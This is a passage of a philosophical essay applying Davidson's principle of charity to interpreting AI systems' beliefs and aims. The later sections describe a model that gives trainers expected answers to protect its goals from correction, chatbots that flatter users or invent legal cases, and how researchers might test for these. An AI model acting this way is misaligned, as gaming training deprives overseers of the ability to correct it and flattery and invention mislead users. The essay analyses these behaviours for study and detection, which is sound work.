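To see why, imagine the shortest computer program that lists the chess player's move in every position. With a few more lines, we can describe her as perfectly rational by saying that she values the listed move at 1 and every other move at 0, and always chooses the highest value. A believable description would say that she wants to win but grabs pawns too eagerly and plays badly when she is tired. This description will normally be longer, because it has to specify how far each move falls short of what she wanted, which the list of moves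 doesn't contain. It will also be almost exactly as long as its opposite, since the two differ only by a pair of minus signs.

The argument depends on which programming language we use to measure length, and someone could design a language in which the believable description was short. But she would have to know which description was believable before she could design the language.

### Charity as the missing assumption

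Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that interpreters need "normative assumptions", which can't be derived from behaviour. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. It rules out the anti-rational player, because we couldn't have any reason to attribute wants to someone whose every action defeated those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore strongly supports Davidson's view that interpreters can't first collect the evidence and then use it to find out whether people are reasonable.

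Davidson compares different interpretations of a person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of stating the same facts, but the comparison has limits. A helper who thinks a player wants to win and one who thinks she wants to lose can agree about every move she will make, but they will give her opposite help. If both accounts of her were adequate, and the only facts were those on which all adequate accounts agreed, there would be no fact about whether she wanted to win. To avoid this result, Davidson needs charity to exclude one of the accounts.

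But assuming perfect rationality would be as bad as assuming none. We would have to treat every mistake as intended, much as the reading of "Gavagai" that maximized agreement treated every mistake as a new meaning. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, someone at a spelling bee gets the word "normative" wrong, calls himself an idiot, blushes and looks at his feet. We conclude that he wanted to spell it correctly, but only by assuming that embarrassment is a sign of having failed at something. Without that assumption, his blushing is just more behaviour to explain. The assumption also needs limits, since a machine that applied it too literally might try to stop people from blushing.

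We can sometimes inspect how machines reach their decisions. A comment below the blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* asks about a chess program that holds on to its bishops. The program may be trying to keep them, or it may be trying to win but overvaluing them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show with a poker example how looking inside an AI system might help, though only up to a point. Alice is playing Bob and has three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. If she wants his money, she is calling because the odds favour her. If she is in love with him and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she is calling because his confidence suggests he has the tens. If Alice were a program, we could check whether her decision depends on a calculation from the cards or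 from Bob's behaviour.

This works only if we know which calculation is which. A programmer may have labelled them, but nobody labels the activity in a brain or a trained network. In those cases we would have to work out what each part represents from what causes it and how the system uses it, which is radical interpretation again on a smaller scale. Internal evidence can rule out many explanations that behaviour leaves open, but the interpreter can't collect it without some charity.

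The post also describes a simpler agent, which presses one button until someone else presses a switch, then presses a second button until someone presses the switch again. We could say that it wants to press the first button and the switch forces it to stop, that it wants to press the second and the switch lets it, or that the switch changes what it wants. Developers face the same choice of interpretations when they train a rude chatbot to be polite. Its new behaviour alone doesn't show whether they have changed its aims or only taught it to hide them.

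Later work has mostly accepted that interpreters need assumptions and asked which ones to use. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes Armstrong's plan to leave most of the inference to the machine, once people have built in the right assumptions and definitions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares the approach with Dennett's intentional stance. We can treat something as having preferences without assuming that it pursues them rationally.

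*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies a similar idea to a system's picture of the world. Suppose a delivery robot always goes round wet floors. It may represent water as dangerous, or it may have learned that people with mops are usually standing nearby. We can't tell which from its behaviour, so we can't be certain how it would treat a wet floor in an empty building. But we may be able to work out the full range of things it might do there. For someone deciding whether to use the robot, knowing that range may be more useful than a confident guess about its beliefs.

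### Which would you rather?

Incoherent choices would be a reason to doubt that a system wants anything, even if behaviour can't prove what it wants. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested how coherent language models' choices are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events and repeatedly asked models which of two events they would prefer. Davidson's later method started from the same kind of choice, but his interpreter didn't yet know what the sentences describing the options meant.

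The researchers then looked for a single scale of values that would predict each model's choices. Such a scale fitted more capable models better. They also looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three events, but for the largest models the chance was below 1 per cent.

Some of the values that emerged were disturbing. The researchers calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

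Critics doubted that such choices revealed anything so definite. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that small changes in how researchers ask such questions can greatly change the results. The original comparison of lives had required GPT-4o to choose. When they repeated it but let GPT-4o say that it had no preference, it mostly gave that answer.

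This is a serious objection to the exchange rate between lives. It weakens the finding about circles less, because a model that was guessing would probably not have produced such a consistent order. But a consistent order may not come from aims. A model might, for example, have learned from its training text how people usually rank such events, and report that ranking without aiming to bring any of them about. To show that the ranking expresses aims, researchers would need to find that it guides what agents do when nobody asks them to choose. Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use applies the same standard to beliefs.

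### When the answer key is wrong

Davidson's principle requires an interpreter to treat a system as right about obvious matters and coherent enough to have beliefs and aims. She need not also assume that it is right about difficult questions, says what it believes, or means well. Whether she should assume these things depends on the system's record and on what she can check.

Sometimes a model deserves the credit that charity gives it. Suppose an examiner sets a model difficult physics calculations and checks its answers against a key that experts prepared. If one answer differs from the key, either the model or the experts may have made a mistake.

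The examiner has to weigh the chance that the model is wrong against the chance that the answer key is wrong, much as Quine weighed a speaker's silliness against bad translation. Suppose the model is right 98 per cent of the time, the key is right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the model is right about 70 per cent of the time. If the model were right only 60 per cent of the time overall, it would be right in about 7 per cent of disagreements.

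So an examiner should be more charitable to a strong model than to a weak one, whereas the charity that Davidson thought we need to understand a speaker at all doesn't vary with the speaker's ability. She also needn't accept the model's answer on trust. Its record gives her a reason to go through the calculation again and see who was right.

### Inventions and flattery

The same generosity causes trouble when a model invents things. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it names a case, a court and a year. No such case exists, but a real one has a similar name and comes from the same court. Following Wilson's rule, she might decide that the chatbot was referring to the real case and got the year wrong.

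That may be correct if the chatbot had encountered the real case and garbled it. But it may have made up a plausible name by following the usual pattern of case names. Then the name doesn't refer to any real case, whereas Charles's remarks are about Julius Caesar, and finding the closest match would only hide the invention. She should understand the chatbot as claiming that a court decided a certain case, and conclude that the claim is false.

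Internal evidence could help her distinguish a mistake from something more like lying, since the words on the screen would be the same either way. It is a mistake if the model internally marks the invented case as true, and more like lying if the model marks it as false but writes it anyway.

Flattery is harder to interpret because it distorts the remarks that an interpreter relies on as evidence. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a poem and says that she wrote it, and the chatbot calls the poem moving. Another user shows it the same poem and says that a rival wrote it, and the chatbot calls the poem sentimental. An interpreter who wanted both remarks to be true could say that the poem is both moving and sentimental. A better explanation is that the chatbot tells people what they want to hear.

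She needs to test this explanation too. She could show the chatbot the poem without mentioning an author and ask about it in several ways. If its judgment changes only when a user has something at stake, she has evidence of both what it thinks of the poem and its wish to please.

Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, and a speaker may not hold true everything he says. So interpreting an AI system's beliefs charitably is no reason to trust what it says. To conceal something successfully, a system needs many true beliefs, including beliefs about what its users know and are likely to check.

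### One answer, two motives

Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but can tell that its trainers expect another. It writes in its reasoning that giving the expected answer would keep training from making it less honest, and then it gives that answer.

The model may value honesty and give an answer it thinks is wrong to protect that value, or it may want the reward for an expected answer, in which case the thought about honesty has no effect. As with the losing move at chess, different aims combine with different reasoning to produce the same behaviour. The written reasoning is evidence, but it is consistent with both explanations, and models don't always report accurately why they do things.

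The more flattering explanation isn't obviously more reassuring, because if it is correct, the model misled its trainers on purpose, though for the sake of honesty. Davidson's principle doesn't favour either explanation, since under both the model is coherent and has much the same true beliefs about its situation.

Unlike in the case of the reversed chess player, these two explanations make different predictions in other situations. Researchers could tell the model that they will grade its answers but never use them for training. A model that was only protecting its honesty would no longer have a reason to give the expected answer, while one that wanted good grades still would. This test only works if the model believes the researchers. If it suspects that they will train on its answers anyway, it may still give the expected answer for either reason. The researchers would therefore have to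 find out what the model believes to find out what it wants, and a probe for what it marks as true might help.

Suppose a model adjusts its answers during training to protect goals that it believes its developers want. A model with a harmful aim could reason the same way and be just as easy to understand, so the first model's apparent intention to help may be less reassuring than an interpreter might think.

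The helpful model could also be wrong about what its developers want. Trainers normally correct that kind of mistake, but a model that adjusts its behaviour to protect its goals may keep them from correcting it.

A child who calls a bench a table learns from her mother's reaction, and her mother can tell from what she says next whether she has understood. Suppose instead that the child said "bench" only to stop the corrections and still thought it was a table. To find this out, her mother would have to overhear her when the child thought nobody was listening. Developers who suspect that a model is choosing its answers to influence its own training are in a similar position, so they can't rely only on the answers it gives while it thinks they are training it.
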